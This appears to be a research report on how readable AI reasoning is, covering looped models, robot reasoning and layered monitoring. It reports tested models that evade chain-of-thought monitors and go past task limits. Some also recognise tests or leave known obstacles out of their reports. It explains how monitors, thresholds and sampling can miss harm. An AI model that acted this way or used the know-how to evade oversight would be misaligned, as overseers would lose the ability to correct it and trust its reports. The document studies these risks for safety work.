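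In one example, the models had to answer a question about fast particles reaching a detector while alternating capital and small letters throughout. Much of GPT-5.5's text was about whether to comply, and in the end it didn't. Sol switched to symbols. Astra did the whole calculation in alternating letters and got it right. In another example, the question was which official had a certain nickname, and the instruction was to think about anything except the question. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug by the window, then gave the correct answer. It could do this because it was able both to control what it wrote and to find the answer without using the text.

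UK AISI ran its own similar test with different tasks, and Astra complied 93% of the time and Sol 48%. As with earlier models, control dropped sharply over longer stretches of reasoning.

It is unclear why control rose in Astra during reinforcement learning, when OpenAI had previously seen it fall. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not put significant training pressure on the content of the reasoning. Such pressure would be an obvious explanation, because rewarding or punishing that content teaches a model to write what the grader likes. The company did find that control rose together with the ability to work without writing out reasoning, but it cautioned in a later study that both are imperfect proxies for monitorability.

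The tests also measure how well a model follows instructions. A model that writes in lowercase because a user asked has hidden nothing, and it may never use the skill for anything else. However, OpenAI did find some sign that a model might hide its reasoning unprompted. In one evaluation, Astra wrote much less when told only that a monitor was reading its chain of thought.

In the worst case, a chain of thought would read like ordinary working but carry a hidden plan in code, which researchers call steganography. OpenAI tested for this by asking Astra to secretly solve hard mathematics problems while doing a programming job. It chose problems that Astra can't solve without writing out much of its working. Astra could solve them during the job, but the monitor detected the stray mathematics. The company concludes that the risk of evasion is probably greatest for misbehaviour that takes little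 reasoning. This is reassuring about long plots, though the test only shows what Astra did with the prompts its testers thought of. It is less reassuring about shorter ones, because a model may now need little reasoning to solve a problem that takes a person half an hour.

Reasoning text can also become harder to follow even when the model isn't hiding anything. AISI found that Astra's unedited reasoning was generally understandable, but more compressed than that of earlier models and with more unclear phrases. There were early signs that it becomes less legible late in long tasks. Outsiders may not see this text at all. AISI planned to monitor its cyber tests using summaries of the reasoning, but found that up to 80% of them were missing on long tasks. A hospital that rents its agent over the internet and sees only summaries would have no reasoning to read where a summary is missing.

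### Layers that run more than once

Everything described so far can happen in an ordinary transformer. A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth model, runs the same layers several times for each token. If 25 layers run 4 times, the model's internal state goes through 100 layers of computation, as it would in a network with 100 separate layers, and the model writes nothing between the four rounds.

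An ordinary 25-layer network can also reach a depth of 100, but only by writing text and reading it back. This takes four runs, which produce at least three tokens of text. The table shows the calculation for two problems in which each step depends on the one before, assuming for simplicity that one layer does one step.

| Network | Separate layers to store | Fewest tokens written along the way, 100 steps | Fewest tokens written along the way, 1,000 steps |
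|---|---|---|---|
| 25 layers, run once per token | 25 | 3 | 39 |
| 100 layers, run once per token | 100 | 0 | 9 |
| 25 layers, run 4 times per token | 25 | 0 | 9 |
| 25 layers, run 40 times per token | 25 | 0 | 0 |

The minimum amount of text is the same in the second and third rows. In this respect, Pachocki is right that looping is no worse than adding ordinary layers if total depth grows only modestly. His critics fear the case in the last row. To get ten times the depth from ordinary layers, a developer has to build and store a network with ten times as many layers, whereas a developer using loops only has to increase the number of loops.

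Many designs loop only part of the network. The depth is then the number of layers that run once plus the number of looped layers times the number of loops, so 20 layers that run once and 20 that loop 4 times also give a depth of 100. A looped model still writes tokens and can produce a long chain of thought, but the loops let it do more computation between one token and the next.

Developers have commercial reasons to build models that do part of their reasoning outside the text. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model*, cites studies in which looped models matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. He adds that leaving part of the reasoning out of the text makes it harder for a competitor to train a copy of the model on its output.

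Researchers can test whether loops make a model's text less informative, though so far only on small models. In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) used two models from ByteDance's Ouro family, which they believe was the only open family that could both reason well and run with different numbers of loops. The larger model has 48 layers and normally runs them 4 times, for a depth of 192. They also ran both models with 6 and 8 loops. Nothing else about the models changed, so any difference in the text should come from the number of loops.

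They gave the models eight kinds of task and put a clue in each. In five of them, the clue was the correct answer, presented as the user's guess. They then scored how often the chain of thought mentioned that the model had used the clue, using the same formula as Bürger and colleagues. In two stress tests, they also told the model to hide its use of the clue or warned it that a monitor would flag any mention of it.

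With 8 loops instead of 4, the smaller model's score under instructions to hide the clue fell from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic puzzles, from 40.8% to 23.6% on science questions and from 54.4% to 43.6% on engineering questions. Its scores on the other five kinds of task hardly changed. In one logic puzzle, the model had to work out which of five students had written which chapter. With 4 loops, it repeatedly referred to the user's guess in its reasoning and looked for a way to reach that answer without seeming to rely on it. With 6 loops, it treated the guess as a check on its own work. With 8 loops, it gave the same answer and never mentioned the guess.

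Across 32 comparisons, Wang and colleagues found no significant link between the fall in the deeper models' scores and changes in accuracy or text length. Astra's decline differs because shorter text explains most of it.

In the same study, Nanbeige4.2-3B, a looped model that always runs its 22 layers twice, was no harder to monitor than six ordinary models of similar size or depth. Without any instruction to hide the clue, it averaged 81.35%, while the ordinary models averaged between 67.18% and 76.92%. This comparison is weaker evidence than the one within the Ouro family because the models differ in training and in much else, but it counts against the idea that looping by itself ruins a model's text for monitoring.

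The two comparisons suggest that a few loops may do little harm, and that many loops can help a model withhold information when instructed to. We can only guess how far this applies to leading models. The Ouro models have 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, and the researchers left out agent tasks because open looped models couldn't do them.

### What OpenAI has said about Astra's design

In the week of Astra's launch, The Information, a technology publication, reported that OpenAI had built the model partly with recurrent depth. Pachocki replied on X that the report was "confused". According to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026), he neither denied the report nor explained what was wrong with it. Kahn presents the use of loops as fact and reports that Pachocki and several colleagues criticised The Information for causing unnecessary alarm.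 They also said, according to Kahn, that OpenAI had limited its use of the looped design to keep the model's reasoning legible. If that account is right, they have in effect confirmed some looping, though not the number of layers or loops. Wang and colleagues, writing after the launch, still described the use of loops as speculation.

OpenAI has confirmed the decline but disputes its cause. Pachocki expects monitoring to get harder for reasons that don't depend on architecture. At the launch, he said that understanding what models can do gets harder as they become more capable (Bensinger, 2026, *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*). OpenAI writes in the system card that it is "quite confident" that changes in architecture do not explain why Astra has more control over its text than earlier models, but it doesn't say there what those changes were.

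The public evidence doesn't settle the matter. Extra loops would produce a jump in what a model can do without writing, especially on problems with many dependent steps, but more layers or better training might do the same. The architecture could also have contributed indirectly if, as OpenAI's own finding suggests, control over the text rises together with the ability to work without writing, and the new architecture had increased that ability. Testing this would require comparing two otherwise similar models, one trained with the change and one without. OpenAI may have done so, but its account of Astra's monitorability doesn't include such a comparison.

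Much of the criticism was about the example OpenAI was setting. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. Several experts Kahn consulted worried less about Astra than about competitors who might copy the technique and take it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, made that point directly to Pachocki and urged him to lead work on an industry standard. Pachocki was an awkward target for these complaints because, as The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) points out, he had co-written the 2025 paper that asked developers to measure and report monitorability, and OpenAI did so for Astra, with unflattering results.

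### Fewer broken rules, with less to read

OpenAI justifies releasing Astra anyway mainly by pointing to its behaviour. In OpenAI's pre-launch tests, Astra broke restrictions much less often than Sol.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a safety check that had just refused an action | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for a way past a warning or an access barrier | 64% | 19% |
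| Attacked a forbidden system planted as bait during a very hard hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Caused harm such as an unauthorised payment or a data leak in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |

The figures in the first three rows are for the highest reasoning setting. The office figures are for models without the standard instructions on when to ask the user for approval. With those instructions, the rates were 8.0% for Sol and 3.0% for Astra.

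These results are stronger evidence than the halved number of flags in the simulation of programming tasks. OpenAI identified misbehaviour in that simulation by judging the chain of thought, which Astra can leave short or bland, but an attack on a planted system can be detected from Astra's actions alone. OpenAI also built the tests with the safety check and the warnings after Astra had finished training, so Astra can't have been trained on them.

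It is unclear whether Astra behaves the same way when it isn't being tested. In the programming simulation, Astra's written reasoning included the possibility of a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every case in which either model had written about this possibility, Astra still received 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is some evidence that the difference doesn't depend on Astra suspecting a test, but a model that can do half an hour's mathematics without writing out the steps can presumably also recognise a test without writing that down.

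One outside result points the other way. UK AISI placed the models in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Financial Express reports that Astra completed an attack on outside software suppliers in 29.2% of runs, and Sol in 6.3%. Astra often noted the limits of its task in its reasoning and went past them anyway. In the runs that OpenAI describes, the behaviour appeared in 60 of 499 when the instructions didn't mention the internet and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out. Astra also often suspected, correctly, that the exercise was a simulation, and the institute couldn't yet tell how much this affected its behaviour. Astra probably keeps to stated limits better than Sol does, but it may be more likely to overstep limits that are only implied.

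Good behaviour did not reassure everyone at OpenAI. The Stack quotes Tomek Korbak, who still worked there when Astra came out, as saying he was "deeply worried" by the trend because monitoring the chain of thought "has no good substitute now". In the system card, OpenAI promised not to accept further losses in monitoring beyond an unspecified limit unless it had new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations.

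The trend continued with GPT-6.2 Astra. According to OpenAI's system card, as quoted on the blog thezvi, the model is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests and shows more signs of recognising when it is being tested. It performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. At the hospital, a delivery report could omit the closed fire door.

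## How robot models reason and how much of it can be read

Robot models output movement, and they produce text about their reasons only if a developer has trained them to. Developers have usually done this to improve performance, not to help overseers. Language-model agents already produce text, so the worry with them is that the text will become shorter or less informative.

Suppose the hospital buys a second robot, with two arms, to unpack the saline and shelve it on the ward. Developers have two common ways to turn the instruction "put the saline on the second shelf" into arm movements.

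### From an instruction to a movement

The simpler design uses a single VLA for the whole job. The model takes in images, an instruction and sometimes a record of what came before. Developers train it mainly by imitation, on recordings of robots doing tasks correctly. *10 Open Challenges Steering the Future of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Poria, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) divides these models into two groups by the form of their output.

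Discrete-action models predict movements the way a language model predicts words. OpenVLA, an open model, describes each movement with seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for the change in its rotation, and one for whether it is open or closed. Each number is sorted into one of 256 bins, which replace the 256 least-used tokens in the language model's vocabulary, so the model predicts a movement as a sequence of seven tokens. Models of this kind produce about 3 to 5 movements a second, which is too slow for tasks that need rapid corrections.

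Continuous-action models add a small network, called an action expert, that takes the internal state of the larger vision-language model as input and generates a smooth sequence of movements all at once. These models need more computing power to train but are better suited to fast control. The larger model passes information about the scene to the action expert as vectors, with no words in between.

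The other common design splits the work between a planner and a controller. Google DeepMind's report *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a commercial system of this kind. It works in a loop:

1. The planner, a vision-language model, reads the request, looks at the camera images and searches the web if it needs to.
2. It writes one instruction in ordinary language, such as "pack the rain jacket into the luggage".
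3. The controller, which is itself a VLA, turns the instruction into movements.
4. The planner judges from new images whether the step has succeeded, and writes the next instruction.

The planner's instructions change only when a step ends, while the controller has to keep adjusting the arms. Models can be too slow even for judging whether the robot has succeeded. When Google ran this check five times a second and took the delay into account, models often took so long that their answers no longer matched the scene.

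| | Single VLA without written reasoning | Planner with a separate controller |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Images and an instruction | Planner: images, a request and results from tools. Controller: images and the planner's instruction |
| Output | Movements | Planner: instructions in words. Controller: movements |
| Pace | About 3 to 5 movements a second if it writes them as tokens, faster with an action expert | Planner: one instruction per step. Controller: the same as a single VLA |
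| Readable text | The instruction from the user | The request, the planner's reasoning and each instruction |
| Where the text ends | Before the first movement | At the instruction to the controller, unless the controller writes too |

A language model can also control a robot by writing a program for it. *Gemini Robotics* (2025), the report on Google's previous generation of robot models, says a model can do this without any training on robot movements. An overseer can read the program before it runs, but it may not give the reasons for its commands. A command such as "grasp" also leaves the details of the movement to other software.

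### Writing before moving

In embodied chain of thought, a robot model writes out its reasoning after it receives an image and before it moves. In Google's system, both the planner and the controller can do this. When asked to pack a suitcase for London, the planner checks the itinerary and the weather forecast, then instructs the controller to pack the rain jacket. The controller writes a shorter step that covers a few seconds of movement, such as picking the jacket up from the wardrobe. It may divide that step into smaller ones, such as "move the gripper to the left" and "close the gripper". In one demonstration, a water bottle slipped out of a humanoid robot's right hand and landed near its left. The next written thought was to pick it up with the left hand, so anyone reading it would have known the robot's next movement in advance.

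Google's main argument for the written steps is that they help the robot finish long tasks. Going directly from "sort the clothes" to motor commands is hard, so the model does better if it first breaks the request into small steps, using its skill with language and images, and then turns each step into movement.

Most of the planning still happens in the planner. On eight long tasks, the controller working alone with written reasoning scored at most 44% for progress, a measure that gives credit for partly finished work. With the planner it often scored close to 80%. Google also compared its specialised planner with an ordinary Gemini model in the same role:

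| Cause of failure | Ordinary Gemini as planner | Specialised planner |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong plan or instruction | 25.5% | 9% |
| Ending a step too early or too late | 6% | 4% |
| Controller could not do the step | 13% | 9% |

A reader might spot a wrong plan, because the planner writes it down. Failures in the last row are harder to foresee, because the controller's text may read "close the gripper" whether the gripper is about to close on a bag of saline or a patient's drip line.

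Google says the written thoughts also make the robot more transparent and safer, but its evidence for this is qualitative. Showing that a person can follow the thoughts is easier than showing that the robot's movements depend on them.

### What writing costs a moving robot

While the model writes its reasoning, the robot has to wait or carry on with an old plan. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, a study from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, give typical lengths. Their driving model wrote about 130 tokens of reasoning before a decision of 3 tokens. A version of OpenVLA wrote about 172 before a movement of 7. If every token takes equally long, leaving out the reasoning speeds up the response by this factor:

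(reasoning tokens + action tokens) / action tokens

The factor is about 44 (133/3) for the car and about 26 (179/7) for the robot arm. Both factors compare token counts, not measured times.

A model that makes 3 to 5 movements a second spends 0.2 to 0.33 seconds on each. If each movement took 26 times as long, it would take 5 to 9 seconds, and a robot rolling down a hospital corridor at one metre a second would travel at least five metres before its next decision. The true delay would be shorter, because the model spends part of the time for each movement processing the image, which it does only once. It would still be far too long if a patient stepped out of a doorway.

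Better hardware would help, but robots have limited space and power for computers. Poria and colleagues note that many robots therefore run small models on board, which generally perform worse, or send their images to a server, which adds delay and fails when the connection drops.

Developers can also speed up the written reasoning. *Fast ECoT* (2025) describes a method that reuses earlier thoughts and generates several parts of the reasoning in parallel. One version runs the reasoning and the movements asynchronously, so the robot moves without waiting for new text. In that version the movements generally depended less on the text, probably because the text described a moment that had already passed. An overseer would still see fluent reasoning, but could rely on it less to predict what the robot was about to do.

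A more radical solution is to plan in vectors instead of text. Fast-ThinkAct, which Chi-Pin Huang and colleagues published in 2026, uses what its title calls "verbalizable latent planning". The plan is a set of vectors that the system can translate into words. In principle, the robot can act on the vectors at once, and an overseer can ask for the words when they justify the delay.

However, translating a latent plan into words can leave things out. Two latent plans might both be translated as "carry the crate to the shelf", even though one goes round the bed and the other goes over it. To trust the words, an overseer would need evidence that changing the plan changes both the words and the movement together. Lin and colleagues say that earlier studies of latent planning in robots, including Fast-ThinkAct, do not separate the influence of generated reasoning from the influence of the model's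 internal picture of the scene.

Other latent plans have no readable translation. The vectors that a vision-language model passes to an action expert are already close to being such plans, and a looped transformer could do more planning before passing them on. An overseer would then have only activation probes, which can't produce a description of the plan.

### Whether the written reasons drive the movement

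Embodied chain of thought is useful to a monitor only if the robot's movements depend on it. The most direct way to test this is to alter the text and see whether the robot moves differently.

In a test reported in *Fast ECoT*, researchers stopped the model after each step of its reasoning, made it act immediately, and measured how far the movement differed from the one it made after reasoning in full. A large difference means that the missing text mattered. In simulated tasks with a robot arm, the difference was notably small when the model had written nothing. This is probably because the researchers built the model from OpenVLA, which had already learned to act without writing out its reasoning. A model can thus learn to write out its reasoning and still choose movements much as it did before.

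Lin and colleagues instead replaced the reasoning with false reasoning. They tested their main model, which combines an image encoder with a language model of 7 billion parameters, on two driving tasks. In the first, it had to choose a direction in an underground car park by reading signs and markings. This task was scored by F1, which penalizes both missed and wrong answers and has a perfect score of 100%. In the second, the model had to plot five points on a path to a target such as a parked car, and was scored by the average distance from the correct path.

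They first compared versions of the model at three stages of its training, with and without written reasoning before the decision.

| Stage of training | Direction score, no text | Direction score, text first | Path error, no text | Path error, text first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic matching of images and language | 63.73% | 68.89% | 2.23 m | 1.95 m |
| General driving knowledge added | 70.40% | 69.13% | 1.75 m | 1.87 m |
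| Signs and road markings added | 73.49% | 72.14% | 1.82 m | 1.83 m |

Writing out the reasoning helped the weakest version and slightly hurt the stronger ones. The researchers removed this penalty in the strongest version by training it on shorter reasoning that kept to relevant details. It then scored 73.85%, and its path error fell to 1.74 metres.

The researchers then altered the strongest version's text. In one test, they inserted the same passage about an exit sign on the right, ending in a decision to turn right, whatever the camera showed. The direction score fell from 72.14% to 11.84%. In a second test, they kept the model's own description of the scene but swapped words such as "left" and "right", and the score fell to 16.80%.

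These effects are large, and the tests establish that a written conclusion can override what the camera shows, but not that the sentences leading up to the conclusion had any effect. Lin and colleagues argue that the second test rules out simple copying, because the rest of the text still fitted the scene. But the swap also reversed the decision stated at the end, so a model that just copied its last line would have failed in the same way.

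The text had much less influence on the exact path. The inserted passage raised the path error only from 1.83 to 2.00 metres, and the swapped words raised it to 1.88, though some of the path descriptions contained no such words to swap. A second measure agrees with this. Lin and colleagues blanked out the reasoning and calculated how much less probable the correct decision became:

RCC = log p(decision, given the real text) − log p(decision, given blanked text)

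The average was 1.81 for directions and 0.09 for paths. If the logarithms are natural, the text typically made the correct direction about six times as probable, but the correct path only about 1.1 times as probable. A monitor reading this model's text could therefore predict a left turn much better than how close the car would come to a pillar.

The researchers also trained the model to decide first and explain afterwards. This worked better than writing first or not writing, with a direction score of 74.50% and a path error of 1.80 metres. In 90 simulated tasks with a robot arm, OpenVLA succeeded 62.0% of the time without text, 67.1% with the text first and 69.2% with the text last. An explanation written after a decision can't affect it, so the gain over writing nothing must come from training, apparently because learning to explain decisions helps a model make them.

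The two orders required different training, which may also have affected the scores. The best control is a model that Lin and colleagues trained on an equal mixture of both orders. It scored 71.71% when it wrote first and 74.04% when it decided first, which suggests that the order itself matters. The abstract also mentions a model trained to write first and then run in the opposite order, but its result is not in any of the tables.

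Whether written reasoning drives a model's action depends largely on where the developer puts it. If the text comes before the action, a choice such as left or right follows the text's conclusion, but if it comes after, the model has to decide through computation that nobody can read. Lin and colleagues conclude that capable agents decide mainly through this unwritten computation and are better off doing so. The results support the idea that these models can do without text on short tasks. They provide little evidence about long plans, which the study didn't test, or about how much reasoning happens inside the model, because the study counts any decision made without text as latent reasoning.

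Deciding before explaining is worse for an overseer, because the explanation comes too late to help stop the movement, and the robot can skip it when time is short. Developers now have reason to choose this order anyway, because it is faster and, in these tests, more accurate.

### When the words and the movement disagree

Even without editing a model's written reasoning, researchers can check whether it matches what the machine does. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of Alpamayo, an NVIDIA driving model, on 200 scenes. One version had received extra trial-and-reward training, which often improved the planned path even where the written reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

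They then took 66 real driving scenes and used an image generator to add hazards such as a fire, a car on the wrong side of the road or a falling cyclist. A safe car should both mention the hazard and react to it. Alpamayo 1.5 mentioned the hazard appropriately in 16.9% of cases and moved appropriately in 15.4%, but it did both, for matching reasons, in only 4.6%. With one cyclist, it wrote that it would yield but then steered without slowing down. Another model wrote that it needed to slow down, but it sped up.

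Foutter and colleagues tried to close the gap by training a small critic model, Pinocchio, to reward consistency. It checks five links, including whether the description fits the scene and whether the path fits the stated reason. On about 20,000 scenes from Germany, a driving model trained with this reward passed all five checks 61.4% of the time, compared with 43.4% for a model trained only to match expert paths. The second model's average path error was slightly lower, at 4.17 metres instead of 4.32. In the 66 scenes with added hazards, the Pinocchio-trained model mentioned and reacted to the danger 7.6% of the time. That is 1.6 times Alpamayo's rate, but the counts are small, at about five scenes against three.

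These percentages depend on another AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, as the judge, although it agreed with the majority of human judges on 87% to 95% of the examples they checked. More importantly, an explanation that matches the model's path didn't necessarily cause the model to choose it. As Foutter and colleagues acknowledge, a model could choose its path through a process it doesn't write down and still write an explanation that fits. Rewarding the explanation might even teach the model to do this, as it can with a language model. A test like Lin and colleagues' false passages would help to show whether the explanation affects the choice of path.

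### Predicted scenes

Some robot models predict images instead of writing sentences. Poria and colleagues describe one, CoT-VLA, that generates an image of the target state and then works out the movement. Newer world-action models predict the future scene and generate the movement together. A supervisor could watch the predicted video of the saline arriving on the shelf and approve it, which seems easier than reading a page of reasoning.

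Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* that what a world model appears to predict may differ from what it tells the robot to do, so a plausible future can accompany an unsafe action. The predicted video and the movement command are separate outputs, and one can be right when the other is wrong. The video also leaves out much of what matters physically, such as force. An arm looks the same whether it presses on a shelf gently or hard enough to tip it over.

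An attacker could exploit this gap by corrupting the prediction so that a dangerous movement looks safe. Liu and colleagues call a confident but wrong prediction of safety a "predictive safety illusion". Such a prediction may fool people more easily than a written explanation would, because a video of the movement succeeding looks like evidence that it will.

### Planners that call both tools and robots

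The planner in a split design is a language-model agent that can use a robot as one of its tools. Google's planner calls its controller as a tool, alongside web search. In the hospital, one planner could order saline, message a nurse and tell the two-armed robot to clear a shelf.

In *Enabling Extensible Embodied Capabilities with Tools*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave planners more than 100 tools for tasks such as recognising objects, tracking the state of a room, planning a route and controlling movement. Across eight models, the tools raised average scores by 31 percentage points on simulated household tasks and 36 points on navigation, but only 7 on fine manipulation. On three tasks with real robots, every model failed all ten attempts without tools and succeeded in four to nine attempts with them. The failures without tools are weak evidence about robot models in general, because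 these were general-purpose language models such as GPT-5 and Claude, without special training for controlling a robot. GPT-5 also took longer with tools, averaging 107 seconds for a household task compared with 68 without them.

This design gives overseers more to read than a single VLA does. Each call can leave a record of the tool used, its input and its output. If the arm hits a drip stand, investigators can check whether the object detector missed the stand or the planner sent the arm there even though the stand had been detected.

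But a record of what a tool returned doesn't show whether the planner used it. Ignored tool outputs accounted for 47% of the errors on the household tasks and 43% on a similar set. In a separate test, the small model Qwen3-8B wrote a valid tool call 96% of the time but took the right next action only 4% of the time. A log could therefore show that a detector had reported a person beside the shelf, even though the report had no effect on what the robot did next.

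Connecting a planner to tools and robots also spreads its work over more systems, so the whole plan may appear only in the planner's reasoning.

### Reflexes and plans

The main objection to worrying about opaque robots is that most robot models are more like reflexes than minds. A network that turns images into small arm movements several times a second contains no elaborate plan that could be hidden, so there is nothing to gain from reading it.

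For a single VLA without added reasoning, the objection is mostly right. Such a model has learned to copy demonstrations, and Poria and colleagues report that the reasoning skills of language models carry over poorly to the VLAs built from them, which still make mistakes when picking up objects or opening drawers. Google found that its controller planned less well than its planner, and notes that the controller is a smaller model built mainly to produce movement. Such a controller can still hurt someone. For example, it might reach across a bed because none of its demonstrations included a patient. The system may contain no text that would have revealed this risk, so the hospital needs limits on the arm's speed and force more than it needs an explanation.

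The objection is weaker for a controller that writes out its next step before it moves. Its plans cover only seconds, but without the text an overseer would lose a brief warning that the controller is about to take a wrong step.

A robot's planner that can search the web, remember earlier steps and direct both software and machines can make the same long plans as any other language-model agent, and its reasoning can become unreadable in the same ways. The controller that turns those plans into movement may do no reasoning of its own and still carry out a harmful plan accurately.

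In the split design, an overseer can read every order the planner gives the controller as long as the orders are in words, even if the reasons for them are hidden. A single network lacks this safeguard. Reading the orders won't catch harm that comes from a combination of orders that each look harmless. Developers use words because they are a convenient way to connect two models, and no one requires them to. A developer who wanted a faster robot could train the planner to pass vectors to the controller instead, which would make the orders as hard to read as the reasons.

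Models with latent plans are the hardest to judge. Developers add latent reasoning to let the robot plan, which makes the comparison with a reflex less apt. But Lin and colleagues tested unwritten reasoning only on short tasks, so their results don't yet establish whether such a robot has a long plan worth reading.

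## What monitors of tool-using agents catch and miss

What an agent or a robot's planner writes down helps an overseer only if someone reads it in time, and people can't read most of it. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) gives the example of a person trying to check more than 10,000 lines of complex code by hand. OpenAI found that a second language model could do some of this work by reading the first model's chain of thought and flagging signs of cheating. By December 2026, according to Taylor and colleagues, it was common for one language model to monitor another's actions, chain of thought or both.

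AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) lists mistakes, attempts at unauthorised actions and unapproved strategies among the things good monitoring can detect. A monitor can be useful without establishing whether the agent meant harm.

### From a record to an alarm

Suppose the hospital has a monitor for its supply agent. At 2:29, the agent logs a delivery that hasn't arrived, and the following happens:

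1. The monitor receives the agent's instructions, its latest tool calls and their results. It also receives the chain of thought if the developer shares it.
2. It compares this record with a description of what to look for, such as false log entries, and returns a score from 0 to 1 for how likely it is that something is wrong. Here the score is 0.7.
3. Ordinary software compares the score with a threshold. The hospital has set the threshold at 0.6, so the alarm goes off.
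4. The software either holds the log entry back or lets it through and alerts the night manager.
5. The night manager checks the record and sends someone to the fire door.

The hospital has to choose the threshold. At 0.8 the monitor would have missed the false entry, and at 0.1 the night manager might get an alarm every time a robot waits for a lift. Researchers can compare monitors fairly by fixing the rate of false alarms first. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI agents can do, did this in a January 2026 study. It set the thresholds so that monitors flagged 5% of the runs in which the agent had done nothing wrong, then measured how many of the other runs they caught. For one pair of agent and monitor, the threshold was 0.12.

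A large developer may use several monitors in sequence. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes four layers of monitoring that the company uses on its own agents. The early layers use little computing power, and the later ones use more on fewer cases. The details in the table come from NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* and Diario TI's *OpenAI*.

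| Layer | What it examines | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Activation probes | Patterns in the model's internal numbers | Anything that looks suspicious, plus a random 5% of the rest |
| 1. Reviewing model | The agent's recent conversation, chain of thought and tool use | Signs of deception, unauthorised action or attempts to manipulate a test |
| 2. Investigating agent | The agent's full history, and evidence that the investigator gathers by running code in isolation | Incidents that may need someone to step in |
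| 3. Automated investigation, for sensitive work | The agent's record alongside network logs and other data | Cases that a person should see |

For its most advanced training runs and its internal programming agents, OpenAI skips the probes and uses only the reviewing model. The model checks them after every turn and whenever an agent runs short of space and condenses its record so far. OpenAI is moving towards checking them at least every 30 minutes. The most urgent alerts go to the company's security and training teams.

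Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in September 2026 a model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been closed off. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person started reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the training run was still going. Even with this quick human response, the supply agent, at 1,000 actions a day, would take about 12 more actions in 18 minutes, and an agent working at full speed on a computer could take far more.

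### A million actions a day

Harmful actions are rare, which makes even a very accurate monitor hard to use. In another invented example, a company runs the supply agent in 1,000 hospitals, and each agent takes 1,000 actions a day. Of these 1,000,000 actions, 10 are harmful. The company's monitor catches 90% of harmful actions and raises a false alarm on only 0.1% of harmless ones:

Harmful actions found = 10 × 0.9 = 9

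False alarms = 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

The monitor misses just one harmful action a day, but fewer than 1 in 100 of its alarms are real. If each alarm takes ten minutes to check, the company needs about 168 hours of work a day, or 21 people on eight-hour shifts. Cybersecurity has had this problem for longer. Madhulika Srikumar and Vinh Nguyen (2026) point out in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* that security analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and cite a figure of 71% for the share of these analysts who experience burnout.

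The company could raise the threshold. Suppose this cuts false alarms to 0.01%, or about 100 a day, but also lowers c, the share of harmful actions the monitor catches, from 0.9 to 0.6. The hospital saw the same drop when it switched to a model whose reasoning it couldn't read. Too many false alarms can therefore weaken oversight as much as unreadable reasoning does.

Layering monitors is a better solution. If a second monitor checks the 1,009 alarms, keeps 90% of the real ones and dismisses 99% of the false ones, people have only about 18 alarms a day to review, of which about 8 are real. But the two monitors together miss 1.9 harmful actions a day instead of 1. The calculation also assumes that the second monitor does well on the cases the first got wrong, which may not be true if they are similar models.

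The harmful action that the first monitor missed never reaches the second. This is why OpenAI also passes on a random 5% of what its probes don't flag. In the example, a 5% sample would add about 50,000 harmless-looking actions a day and include the missed one about once every 20 days. That is a lot of checking for one discovery, but without such samples the company would know little about what its monitor misses. *Monitoring AI Systems In Production* (Gauci, 2026) summarises a report in which the US standards agency NIST found that reliable data on the right answers is often unavailable at scale once a system is in use. NIST also found no validated methods or agreed metrics for monitoring AI systems in operation. Published catch rates therefore come mostly from tests in which researchers know where the misbehaviour is.

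Rare harm also makes monitors hard to score. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, the study behind OpenAI's tests of whether monitors can read its models, reject the common F1 score for this reason. F1 combines the share of harmful actions caught with the share of alarms that are real, so it changes when harm becomes rarer even if the monitor stays the same. They instead multiply the share of harmful cases caught by the share of harmless cases correctly cleared. For the invented monitor:

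| | 1 action in 10 is harmful | 1 action in 100,000 is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Share of alarms that are real | 99% | 0.9% |
| F1 | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| Share caught × share cleared | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The score in the last row suits researchers who compare models that misbehave at different rates. But a company that pays people to check the alarms also needs the first row, because a monitor can score 0.90 while nearly all its alarms are false.

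### How much the reasoning adds

METR's study measured what a monitor gains from reading an agent's reasoning. It gave agents an ordinary software task and told them to do a second, unrelated task without alerting the monitor. The second task ranged from counting the odd numbers in a short list to solving a puzzle that takes a person two hours. The monitor received the main task and a record of the agent's work, but not the instructions for the second task.

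The monitors caught on average 52% of the runs in which GPT-5 completed the second task when they could not see its reasoning, and 80% when they could. METR's summary describes the gain as over 50 percentage points, but by these figures it is 28 points, or about 54% more runs caught.

Access to reasoning made much less difference for Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR had only summaries of that model's reasoning, which may have left out the incriminating parts. The monitors also caught Sonnet very often without seeing its reasoning, so they had less room to improve. The study doesn't show which explanation is right. The answer matters to customers such as the hospital, who often get only summaries.

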